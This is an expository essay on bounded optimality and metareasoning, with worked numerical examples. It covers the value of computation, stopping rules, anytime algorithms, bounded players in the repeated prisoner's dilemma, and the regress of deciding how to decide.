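The mail sorter runs the same program on every letter, but an agent can often do better by adjusting its effort to the task. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy, a right answer earns 1 point and each second of thought loses 0.02 points. A quick rule takes no time and is right on 95 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones. A four-second search is right on 99 per cent of easy tasks and 90 per cent of hard ones. A third program spends half a second on a test that perfectly sorts easy tasks from hard ones, then applies the quick rule to the easy ones and the search to the hard ones.

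| Program | Share right | Average seconds | Net value at 0.02 a second | Net value at 0.10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 0.945 − 0.050 = 0.895 | 0 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Always search | 0.981 | 4 | 0.901 | 0.581 |
| Test, then rule or search | 0.945 | 0.9 | 0.927 | 0.855 |

The third program is right less often than the search, but it takes less than a quarter as long. Searching adds 0.04 to the chance of a right answer on an easy task and 0.50 on a hard one, with a time penalty of 0.08 in both cases. So if the machine can run only these programs, the third, which includes the test, is bounded-optimal when the penalty is 0.02 a second.

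An agent that could sort the tasks without reducing its earnings would earn 0.937. No program here reaches that figure, because sorting takes half a second and reduces earnings by 0.01. This example shows the difficulty with metalevel rationality, which defines the ideal deliberation for each task without counting what the agent loses by identifying it.

If each second of thinking takes 0.10 off the agent's payoff, the quick rule is best, because the time spent on even the short test lowers the payoff more than the result raises it. The quick rule stops being best when the deduction falls below about 0.056 a second. Below about 0.012 a second, the deduction is so small that the agent should search every time.

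### Who sets the problem

Which program is best in this example depends on the mix of tasks, the speed of the machine and how much value is lost with each second of computation, so "the best program" is undefined until someone specifies all three.

At 0.02 a second, the program with the test is best if the share of hard tasks is between about 2.4 and 75 per cent. With fewer hard tasks the agent should always use the quick rule, and with more it should always search. So even a careful designer may build the wrong program if she is wrong about the environment. AIXI has a similar weakness, because its choices depend on the language used to weight its hypotheses. But a designer with a specific job in mind can often check her assumptions, for instance by counting how many of last month's tasks were hard.

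Bounded optimality is also a more useful standard when the environment includes more questions than the machine could store answers to, so that a good program has to compute. Suppose the environment consists only of Savage's bet on one remote digit of π. The best program prints the right digit without computing it. That program is bounded-optimal even if the designer has no idea which digit it prints, because *V* depends on the actual digit.

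On a machine four times faster, always searching would earn 0.961 and the program with the test only about 0.941. The line between machine and program is usually clear for a computer but much less clear for a person. A slow reader might have a slow machine or a bad reading habit, and only the habit would count against her.

The value of a second depends on what else the agent could do with it. Icard observes that a separate penalty for using time or memory is redundant if the theorist can list every possible use of the agent's resources, because the comparison between programs then already includes what each one would prevent the agent from doing. Usually nobody can make such a list, so the theorist uses a penalty as a stand-in. The right penalty varies from job to job, since a minute's delay is presumably worse in intensive care than in tissue pathology. Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs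 and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, describes working with physicians in both fields to find out how they valued speed, accuracy and clear explanations in a diagnostic program.

A bounded-optimal program is the best one only for a particular machine, particular environments and particular utilities. I am suspicious of any claim of bounded optimality that omits these details, since one can invent an environment that rewards almost any behaviour.

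### Finding the best program

Even when all the details are settled, finding the best program can be as hard as the original task. Icard cites work arguing that this difficulty also limits what we could expect evolution to find. Hüllermeier and colleagues looked at software that automatically chooses a learning method for a dataset, which is a natural place to apply bounded optimality. It seemed to them that the existing tools were not provably optimal in this sense.

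The mail sorter is an exception because its programs are so simple. Forty networks, run in order of increasing accuracy, give 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's method builds the best sequence in on the order of a million steps. It also tolerates errors. If each network is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimates of accuracy are off by at most 0.01, the resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger space of programs, and they acknowledged that the whole framework might be inadequate.

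How much the difficulty matters depends on who does the searching and how often they use the result. In the three-program example, the test gains 0.026 per task over always searching. If finding that program costs as much as 1,000 right answers are worth, the effort pays for itself after about 38,500 tasks. A designer who will sell a million copies can afford it, whereas an agent facing a single task cannot. (An agent that tries to work out whether the search is worthwhile faces a regress.)

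### When the other player is limited too

In a game, the best program also depends on the other player's program, and a limit on computation can change which behaviour is optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

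Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. For players with unlimited computation, every equilibrium of this game has both of them defecting throughout.

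Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that limited players can do better than unlimited ones. His players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the current state and the opponent's move determine the next state. Copying the opponent's last move takes two states. Cooperating with a cooperative opponent for 99 rounds and then defecting in round 100 takes 100 states, because the automaton can count rounds only by moving through new states. A player with fewer states cannot exploit the last round in this way.

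The theorem also covers players with far more states than there are rounds. Neyman states it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* for any whole number *k* and a long enough game of *T* rounds. If each player has between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, some equilibrium gives an average payoff within 1/*k* of the payoff from full cooperation. With *k* = 3 and a million rounds, assuming that is long enough, each player could have anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states, and some equilibrium would still give an average of at least 2.67 a round.

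Players with that many states could easily count to a million, so the equilibrium has to use up their memory. In one construction, they begin by exchanging long random sequences of moves, which they must reproduce later. Any mistake leads to permanent defection. Remembering the sequences takes up the states that a player would need to keep track of the last round. If both players have a number of states exponential in the number of rounds, they can remember the sequences and also keep track of the last round. The only equilibria are then those of players with unlimited memory, so more memory can leave both players worse off.

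Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality in which memory is limited instead of speed. Both players still maximise utility, but they choose from a smaller set of programs.

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but constant defection is also still an equilibrium. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the approach because cooperation usually depends on a pattern complex enough to use up the machine's capacity, and any noise breaks that pattern. The type of machine also matters. According to *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, later work on Turing machines found that cooperation is sustainable in finitely repeated games only if the complexity of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

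The equilibria also depend on whether the theorist caps the number of states or penalises each one. Icard considers an endlessly repeated game with a penalty for each state. Suppose the penalty is 1 and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Two players who cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever, each earn 30, or 28 after the penalty for their two states. Either could earn 29 by cooperating unconditionally, which takes only one state. But the other could then earn 39 by always defecting. With any such penalty, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round.

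Cooperation can survive in a slightly different form. Suppose both players defect in the first round, cooperate from then on, and return to the opening defection if the other player ever defects. Each earns 26 after paying for two states. Now neither can save a state, because each needs one for the opening defection and another for cooperating, and a player who always defects earns only about 23. (Icard's own illustration has each round count for three-quarters as much as the last. At that rate the arrangement fails narrowly, since always defecting earns 8.14 against 8.)

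## Deciding when to stop thinking

The mail sorter stops working on a letter when the next one arrives, but most agents get no such signal. A chess player with an hour on her clock, or a traveller with a free evening and a long list of hotels, has to judge when more thought is no longer worthwhile. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop.

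### The value of a computation

Thinking improves a choice only if it might change what the agent does. In 1966 Ronald Howard used this idea to work out how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of information. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good with separately applying it, in 1968, to the results of one's own computations. The value of a computation *c* is

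$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu'_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i - \text{cost}(c)$$

where μ with subscript *i* is the expected value of act *i* now, and μ′ is its expected value once the agent has seen the result of the computation. In words: take the expected value of the best act after computing, subtract the value of the best act now, and subtract the cost.

Suppose one option is worth 10 for sure and another is worth either 4 or 14, with equal chance. The uncertain option is worth 9 on average, so an agent who has to choose now takes the 10. If a computation would first reveal what the uncertain option is worth, half of the time she finds a 4 and keeps the 10, and the other half she finds a 14 and switches, so she gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 14 = 12 on average. This is 2 more than she gets without the computation, so she should perform it if the time and other resources it uses are worth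 less than 2.

If the uncertain option were worth either 8 or 10, it would still be worth 9 on average, but the computation would be worth nothing because no result would make switching an improvement. So an agent can be very unsure about something and still have no reason to think about it.

### One step at a time

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a procedure for running a program. The program always has a default act, the one that currently looks best. It keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then takes the default act. In *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2002) give the example of a chief executive who is about to cut spending but could first run a week-long simulation, which might lead her to close factories instead. The simulation's value is how much better it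 would be to act on its result a week later than to cut spending now.

The simulation's result may be ambiguous and lead the traveller to run a more detailed one. To calculate the exact value of running the first simulation, she would have to average over every sequence of computations that might follow, which is rarely feasible. Russell and Wefald therefore made simplifying assumptions. Their program compares individual computations, not sequences of them. It values each computation as if it were going to act immediately afterwards, which they called the single-step assumption. It also assumes that a delay lowers the value of every option equally, by an amount that depends only on the length of the delay. This last assumption fails for the traveller if the cheapest room is likely to be booked within the hour, because waiting then lowers the value of that option more than the others.

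In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) acknowledged that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, but still used it to choose which positions an Othello program should examine. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions, and theirs examined significantly fewer.

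*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) refined the program so that it could evaluate replies to a move one at a time instead of all at once. The refined program won six games to two against an alpha-beta program that looked six moves ahead, and it examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample. The position counts also exclude the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine, but a ratio of 60 to 1 leaves a lot of room for that overhead.

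### When one step is not enough

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 9 and the sum of two unknown amounts, each of which is 0 or 6 with equal chance. The sum is worth 6 on average, so at first she prefers the 9. If she checks one unknown and finds a 0, the sum is worth 3 on average and she keeps the 9. If she finds a 6, the sum is worth 6 + 3 = 9 on average, which only ties. Checking one unknown is therefore worth nothing by itself, so under the one-step rule she takes the 9 without checking either, however little computation a check requires.

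But she could plan to check the second unknown only if the first turns out to be 6. Both are 6 a quarter of the time, and she then gets 12 instead of 9, so the plan gains ¼ × 3 = 0.75 on average before subtracting anything for the checks. If each check reduces her payoff by 0.2, the average reduction is 0.3, because she always makes the first check and makes the second half of the time. The plan is therefore worth 0.45.

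In practice, a computation can easily have no value by itself and still be useful as the first of several. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20, so she should evacuate if she puts the probability of heavy damage above 0.05. Under the paper's assumptions, she starts at 0.1. If one weather simulation predicts no heavy damage, the probability falls to exactly 0.05 and she is indifferent. If it predicts heavy damage, she evacuates, as she already would have. The first simulation therefore has a one-step value of zero. But a second reassuring simulation would lower the probability to about 0.033, and she could then leave the city alone at an expected cost of 0.67 instead of 1.

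Hay and colleagues explain that changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever an agent following the one-step rule would compute, the best policy is also to compute. So if her estimates are accurate, she may stop too early or pick the wrong computation, but she never continues when she should have stopped. As Callaway and colleagues note, the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. This condition fails in the example with two unknowns, where the first check gains nothing and the second, after a 6, gains 1.5.

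Hay and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the "blinkered" policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but assumes they will all be about the same option. This solves the example, since both unknowns belong to one option. In simulated choices among 25 options, the blinkered policy clearly did better than the one-step rule over a wide range of penalties per computation. The one-step rule soon got stuck where no single computation could change the choice, so lowering the penalty stopped helping it. The blinkered policy requires each computation to be relevant to only one option. This is often false in planning, where many routes may share the same first stretch of road.

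### The full problem

To decide how to think without these shortcuts, the agent can treat thinking as a series of choices in its own right. A Markov decision process is a standard model of such a series, in which each action earns a reward and leads from one state to another with known probabilities. In a metalevel Markov decision process, the states are the agent's possible beliefs and the actions are computations. Each computation has a negative reward equal to its cost. There is one further action, which is to stop, and its reward is the expected value of the act that looks best at that point. The value of having beliefs *b* is then

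$$V(b) = \max\left\{\max_i \mu_i(b),\ \max_c \left[-\text{cost}(c) + \sum_{b'} P(b' \mid b, c)\, V(b')\right]\right\}$$

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of performing the best computation and then continuing optimally from whatever beliefs *b′* result.

We can solve this by working backwards. In the example with two unknowns, suppose the agent has found a 6. Stopping is worth 9, while checking the second unknown is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 9 − 0.2 = 10.3, so she should check. If she has found a 0, she should stop, which is worth 9. At the start, checking is therefore worth ½ × 10.3 + ½ × 9 − 0.2 = 9.45, which is 0.45 more than stopping.

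The best computation can depend on options it gives no information about. In an example adapted from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. Investigating either one reveals its value but reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If these are the only options, she should investigate A first. After these reductions, that gains an average of 0.05 over choosing B immediately, while starting with B gains 0.0125. Now add an option C that is worth 0.9 for certain. This is less than the 1 she already expects from B, yet she should now investigate B first, which gains 0.175, compared with 0.1125 for starting with A. Finding out that B is bad has become more useful because she can choose C instead. So she cannot find the best computation by scoring each one only on the option it concerns.

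Hay and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. In their example, one action succeeds half of the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. Both rates are equally likely, and the agent can simulate the second action as often as she likes. Whenever her simulated successes and failures are equal in number, her credences return to their starting values, so she has as much reason to continue as she had at the start, however many simulations she has run.

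Suppose a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.005. The best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But about one time in 660 it takes 18 or more, which costs at least 0.09, while knowing the second action's success rate for certain would have been worth only 0.083 at the outset. (These figures use a 4/9 chance that two simulations give one success and one failure. Hay and colleagues give 1/3, which looks like a slip.) The agent can't recover what she has already spent by stopping, so it shouldn't affect whether she continues. The best policy still stops with probability 1, and the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation.

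The full problem soon becomes unmanageable because there are so many possible beliefs. Callaway and colleagues used a planning task in which the agent can uncover rewards at the points of a branching tree. Each reward is either still hidden or known to be good or bad. With 15 rewards there are about 14 million possible belief states, and with 31 about 600 trillion. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning for a general class of problems. He concludes that, once the effort is counted, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, though a modest amount may do better than both.

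### Learning a policy

Callaway and colleagues avoid solving the full problem by training a program to estimate the value of a computation. If more computation never makes the expected decision worse, the benefit of computing in the best way lies somewhere between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the one-step value. The upper one is the value of perfect information, or how much the decision would improve if the agent learned everything. Their method estimates the value of computation as

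$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(c, b) = w_1 \text{VOI}_1(c, b) + w_2 \text{VPI}(b) + w_3 \text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(c, b) - w_4\, \text{cost}(c)$$

VOI₁ is the one-step value before costs, VPI is the value of perfect information, and VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the unknowns relevant to the computation. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, since one computation may lead to others that also have costs. The program tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps the ones that earn the most after costs.

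Suppose the program gives a weight of ½ each to the one-step value and the value of perfect information, and a weight of 1 to the cost. In the example with two unknowns, this crude mixture leads the agent to follow the best plan exactly. The first check scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.175, so she performs it. The second check scores 1.3 if she found a 6, so she continues, and −0.2 if she found a 0, so she stops.

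Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on a yes-or-no prediction worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong, where the agent could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before answering. Across all the penalties they tried for gathering evidence, the learned policy earned at most 5.2 per cent less than the best possible policy and on average 20 per cent more than the one-step rule. They also calculated which weights best fitted the true value of computation. When the penalty for each piece of evidence was 0.001, perfect information had a larger weight than the one-step value. When it was 0.1, the best fit was the one-step rule. This makes sense, because with a large penalty a second piece of evidence is rarely worth gathering.

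The second task was to choose among two to five options after at most 24 simulations, and the third was the branching tree. The table gives average earnings after costs, which for the tree are per step.

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | not computed for larger trees |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered (adapted for the tree) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
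| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the two smallest sizes of tree, where the best policy could be calculated, the learned policy earned 0.367 per step and the best policy earned 0.373. A general-purpose neural network trained on the task of choosing an option earned only 0.58, despite having more than five times as much practice. I think the learned policy did better largely because of its formula. Its designers had already worked out which quantities matter, so training had to find only a few weights.

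In the tornado problem, Callaway and colleagues gave the manager 24 hours to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities, with each simulation taking between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing a simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Even when they counted this as 3.6 seconds, all the choices together took no longer than one simulation, and the learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities. An even spread is a weak comparison, though, because it doesn't use the results of earlier simulations. They also didn't count training time against the 24 hours, which is fair only if the manager reuses the policy for many storms.

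The method assumes that the agent has an exact model of what its own computations do. In the tornado example, the agent knows how likely each simulation is to predict heavy damage. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so on large problems the program must approximate this value too.

### Algorithms with an answer at any time

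An agent can decide to stop much more easily if it always has a usable answer. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Schut and Wooldridge mention a method for the travelling salesman problem that starts with some round trip and repeatedly improves it. A designer can run such a program on many problems and plot the average quality of its answers against running time. This curve is called a performance profile.

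Suppose a program's answer is worth 40, 60, 70 and 75 after one, two, three and four minutes, before subtracting 8 for each minute used. The successive minutes add 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the program should stop after three minutes, because the fourth adds less than 8.

Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean used performance profiles to divide time between tasks with different deadlines. Their procedure works backwards from the last deadline. Suppose one task is due in three hours and another in five. Successive hours on the earlier task gain 10, 6 and 2, and successive hours on the later task gain 9, 7 and 5. The last two hours go to the later task because the earlier task's deadline has passed. The procedure then gives two of the first three hours to the earlier task and one to the later task, for a total gain of 37. Boddy and Dean's proof that the procedure is optimal assumes diminishing returns.

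Real algorithms often improve in jumps. A route planner might make little progress for a while and then find a way round the other side of an obstacle. Suppose three successive minutes of planning add 40, 5 and 20 to the value of the route, and each minute of delay takes away 8. A program that looked only one minute ahead would stop after the first minute with a net value of 32, though three minutes would give it 41. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* handles this by working backwards through the possible levels of quality at each time, taking into account the uncertainty in the profile and the value lost by checking on progress.

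A profile may also be a poor guide to the current problem, because it is an average over other problems. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* instead predicts further improvement from the program's progress on the current problem, with no preparatory runs, and reports better results than existing techniques. Any such prediction can be wrong, because a program that is about to improve sharply can look just like one that has finished improving.

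In 1987 Horvitz described what an algorithm should be like if nobody knows how much time it will get. He criticized computer scientists for judging algorithms by how long they took to finish, as if an unfinished computation were worthless. His first requirement, value dominance, is that over some range of running times, more time should increase the net value of the result. The second, value continuity, is that slightly less time should make the result only slightly worse, which Horvitz called graceful degradation. An algorithm that returns nothing until it finishes badly violates value continuity, because stopping it just before the end loses the whole answer, even if that answer would have been perfect.

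He also required the system to choose the strategy with the highest net value for the problem at hand, and he called this "bounded optimality". This requirement is closer to what Russell and Subramanian later called metalevel rationality, because it applies to one problem at a time.

Horvitz's main example is a system in an intensive-care unit that has to estimate the probability of a respiratory condition while the patient is struggling to breathe. It can run random simulations, which are slow but eventually precise. It can use a simplified network that leaves out the less important links between symptoms and causes, which gives a decent answer sooner. Or it can apply a stored rule at once. Horvitz drew the curves for these methods without numbers, so the values here are invented. Suppose first that delay does no harm. The simulations give an answer worth 30, 55, 75, 85 and 88 after one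 to five minutes, the simplified network gives one worth 50, 60, 64 and 66 after one to four minutes, and the stored rule gives one worth 35 immediately. The table shows the highest value each method can reach when the answer loses a fixed percentage of its value every minute.

| Value lost per minute | Simulations | Simplified network | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **69.2**, after 4 minutes | 54.9, after 3 minutes | 35 |
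| 20% | 38.4, after 3 minutes | **40.0**, after 1 minute | 35 |
| 35% | 23.2, after 2 minutes | 32.5, after 1 minute | **35** |

As the patient gets worse, the system should change its method as well as its stopping time. With a 20 per cent loss, it would do better to switch to the simplified network than to run the simulations, even for the best possible time.

### Bad estimates and bad prices

All of these methods depend on the agent's estimates of what thinking would achieve. For example, the agent with a sure 10 may be overconfident and believe that her other option is worth 8 or 10, when it is really worth 4 or 14. She then gives the computation a value of zero and never performs it. She loses 2 on average, less the value of the resources she saves, and she can't learn this from experience because she never sees the 14s she missed. To catch this error, someone has to make her continue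 past her stopping point in a random sample of cases, and record how often her choice changes and how much she gains.

Noisy estimates lead to the opposite error. Suppose two options are both worth exactly 10, but the agent's method of evaluating one of them returns 8 or 12 at random. If she trusts the results, she expects to end up with ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11, so the evaluation seems to be worth 1 when it is actually worth nothing. This mistake is easier to spot, since she keeps predicting 11 and getting 10.

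An agent can also misjudge how much each second of thought reduces her payoff. In the example with two unknowns, if she assumes that each check reduces it by 0.6 when the true figure is 0.2, she will not start, and so gives up 0.45. If she assumes 0.2 when the true figure is 0.6, she carries out the plan and loses 0.15 on average. Her estimates of the options may be perfect in both cases. One sign of this error is that her net payoff improves when she deliberately thinks for a little more or less time than her rule recommends.

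Hay and colleagues chose a stopping threshold by this kind of trial and error when they applied their methods to Go. They modified Pachi, a strong Go program that chooses moves by simulating the rest of the game many times. Their version stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below the threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. The threshold should therefore equal the value of a simulation on a later move. They didn't know how to estimate that value accurately, so they played 1,000 games on a small board at each of several settings. With the threshold at one-millionth and 10,000 simulations per move, their version won 64 per cent of its games against the standard one.

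Stopping early led to bad moves when there were far fewer simulations per move, and when there were far more, the saved simulations did little to improve later moves. So the value assigned to each simulation may work well with one budget but be wrong for another. The same problem could arise with a cap on a language model's reasoning tokens.

Sezener objects that this method treats each move as having a fixed value, when its value depends partly on how well the player will think afterwards. A chess player who is short of time may be right to avoid a complicated move that would be best if she had another hour. He proposes two ways of valuing moves, one for an agent that will do no more computing and one for an agent that will do an unlimited amount, though most agents are somewhere in between.

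## Stopping the regress of deciding how to decide

Any method for deciding when to stop thinking requires some thinking, because the agent has to compute whether further computation is worthwhile. That computation also takes time, so the agent could first ask whether it is worthwhile, but answering would take another computation, and so on. An agent that had to settle every such question before acting would never act. Savage suspected that any theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes would end in paradox, and this regress may well be the paradox he suspected.

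### The regress

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write the regress as a series of optimisation problems. An agent with unlimited computation looks for the policy π with the highest utility *U*(π). A limited agent should subtract the cost *C*(π) of evaluating the policy, so it solves

$$\max_\pi \left[U(\pi) - C(\pi)\right]$$

But maximising *U* − *C*, which we can call *U′*, is a problem of the same form as maximising *U*. Evaluating *U′* has its own cost, *C′*, which the formula leaves out. Subtracting *C′* as well gives a third problem with the same defect. Mongin (2000) observes in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that the calculation at each level accounts for the costs of the levels below it but not for its own.

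Higher levels of the regress can affect what an agent should do. In an example from Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), an agent can take 100 dollars, or take a payment that is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. Suppose he gives each possibility credence ½, so he is indifferent. Testing the number first would gain him 50 dollars on average, because half of the time he would get 200 instead of 100. But he thinks the test is equally likely to take 10 or 90 dollars' worth of effort, which is 50 on average, so it doesn't seem worth running. Now suppose a friend will tell him for 5 dollars how much effort the test takes. He would then run it only if it takes 10 dollars' worth, which gains him 40 half of the time. Asking the friend is therefore worth 20 − 5 = 15 dollars on average, even though running the test without asking gains him nothing. He might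 then consider whether to check the friend's reliability, which would add another level.

Thorstad distinguishes three worries about the regress. First, there may be no complete description of the agent's problem, because every list of options leaves out the ways of choosing from that list. Second, a complete problem might exist but have no solution. Third, the complete problem might have a solution but be so vast that it has little to do with any problem a limited agent faces.

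An infinite regress isn't always a difficulty. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of planning, the planning would need planning too. He took this to refute the theory that intelligent acts require prior planning. Mongin replies that some infinite sequences are harmless. For example, game theorists assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, and they can define this assumption without mentioning infinity. Even an infinite number of stages might take a finite time. If the first took an hour and each later stage took half as long as the previous one, the total would be two hours. But nothing guarantees that thinking gets quicker at higher levels, and Ortega and colleagues say that the higher-level problem is typically harder.

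### How hard the second level is

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* analyses three tasks that most metareasoning systems have to handle in some form, and all three can be intractable.

One task is to divide thinking time among several problems. For example, a newspaper receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes for each city, which a program can improve. In five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. If it had six hours, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4. Even if the newspaper can predict every saving perfectly, determining whether some division of the time reaches a given total saving is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most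 valuable items within a weight limit. A city where the program achieves nothing for the first few hours is like a heavy item that is useless unless you pack all of it.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the problem is hard only when returns don't diminish and the number of time units is enormous. When returns diminish, Boddy and Dean's procedure finds the best division quickly. Otherwise, the newspaper can count time in whole minutes and build a table of the best saving for each number of cities and minutes. For three cities and 300 minutes, that takes fewer than 300,000 steps.

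The second task is to decide which options to investigate before choosing one. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all, and it has time to test two of the sites. By Conitzer and Sandholm's figures, its best plan is to test for silver, then test for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This plan is worth 2.28 on average, while the best plans that start with copper or gold are worth 2.25 and 2.23. In general, determining just which test should come first is NP-hard, even if the robot can test each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

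In the third task, the agent has to work out what situation it is in. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth nothing, but the wrong move destroys the robot. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop something and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is in a building, since no other test can identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something, which raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 5/12. The robot therefore has to plan what it will do after the first test before it can choose that test.

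Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this last task is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, given unlimited time. These problems include everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe some are harder than anything in NP.

Conitzer and Sandholm's results concern exact solutions in the worst case and were not intended as an argument against metareasoning. An approximate policy can do very well, as Callaway and colleagues' did in choosing weather simulations. But choosing the approximation is a third-level problem, and Conitzer and Sandholm list "meta-metareasoning" among the topics for future research.

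### Following the regress to its limit

Lipman tries to show that the agent's problem can be described completely. He starts with the available acts, adds every computation that could improve the choice among them, then adds every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those computations, and so on. He is looking for a fixed point, a set of options that stops growing because it already contains every way of learning more about its members.

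His agent doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. It may treat "the number is prime" as possible even when arithmetic rules it out. Computing is the process of eliminating such possibilities.

Adding levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is not generally enough. Consider a procedure that performs a computation about the first level, then one about the second, then one about the third, without end. It belongs to no finite level because it uses information from all of them, so even after every finite level there are new options to add. Lipman therefore continues the sequence past all the finite levels, using what mathematicians call transfinite ordinals, and proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point. (The finite levels suffice if every procedure has a limited number of steps, every computation has finitely many possible results, and there is a finite cap on how many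 levels one computation can draw on. A real computer with a deadline plausibly meets these conditions.)

The theorist works through this hierarchy to describe the agent's options as the agent sees them, but the agent doesn't have to. The theorist then assumes that the agent takes the option it perceives as best. Lipman argues that there is no alternative to this assumption, because an agent that thought one option best could choose another only on a whim.

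The proof shows that a complete problem exists, but not how to construct it or how long an agent should think. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given. If the agent with the 500-digit number wrongly believes that the test would take 1,000 dollars' worth of effort, skipping it still counts as optimal. A complete problem may also have no solution, because Lipman puts almost no restrictions on how the agent values its options, and an infinite set of options may have no best member. For example, if the *n*th procedure is worth 1 − 1/*n*, there is always a better one. He adds that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some uncertainty always remains.

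### Whether the answers settle down

Another approach is to check whether higher levels eventually stop changing the decision. *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988) is one of the few systematic treatments of the regress. Mongin later proposed calling a regress harmless if, from some level on, every level leads to the same decision.

His example is a firm that decides how many workers to hire at the current wage and employs programmers, at the same wage, to do the calculation. Suppose profit is highest with 20 workers if the wage is low and 10 if it is high, so the best first-level rule is to hire those numbers. Assume also that rules with more distinct decisions cost more to implement. When the wage is low, the constant rule "hire 20" earns the same profit as the original rule and costs less, so it replaces that rule. When the wage is high,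 "hire 10" replaces it for the same reason. The second-level rule is therefore to use "hire 20" if the wage is low and "hire 10" if it is high. But this rule also has two possible outputs, so the third level replaces it in the same way, and each later level replaces the rule from the level before.

Mongin proves that, under this assumption about costs, the regress converges only if the original rule was constant, meaning that the firm would hire the same number of workers at any wage. Thorstad points out that constant procedures are typically irrational because they ignore the evidence.

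The result depends heavily on the assumption about costs, and Mongin presents it as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem. It also depends on whether the hiring decision or the rule for reaching it has to settle. If all constant rules are equally cheap, the firm hires 20 workers at the low wage and 10 at the high wage on every level, and only the rule keeps changing. A constant rule is cheap only because somebody has already worked out which one to use, just as a program can print a remote digit of π without computing it if the programmer already knows the digit. The firm's costs at the next level include that work, but the same shortcut is available again at the level after that.

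### Stopping at some level

The regress stops for an agent that optimises up to some level and then follows the result without question. Mongin says that such routines may be grossly inefficient, and that an economist who models people this way has given up the claim that they optimise.

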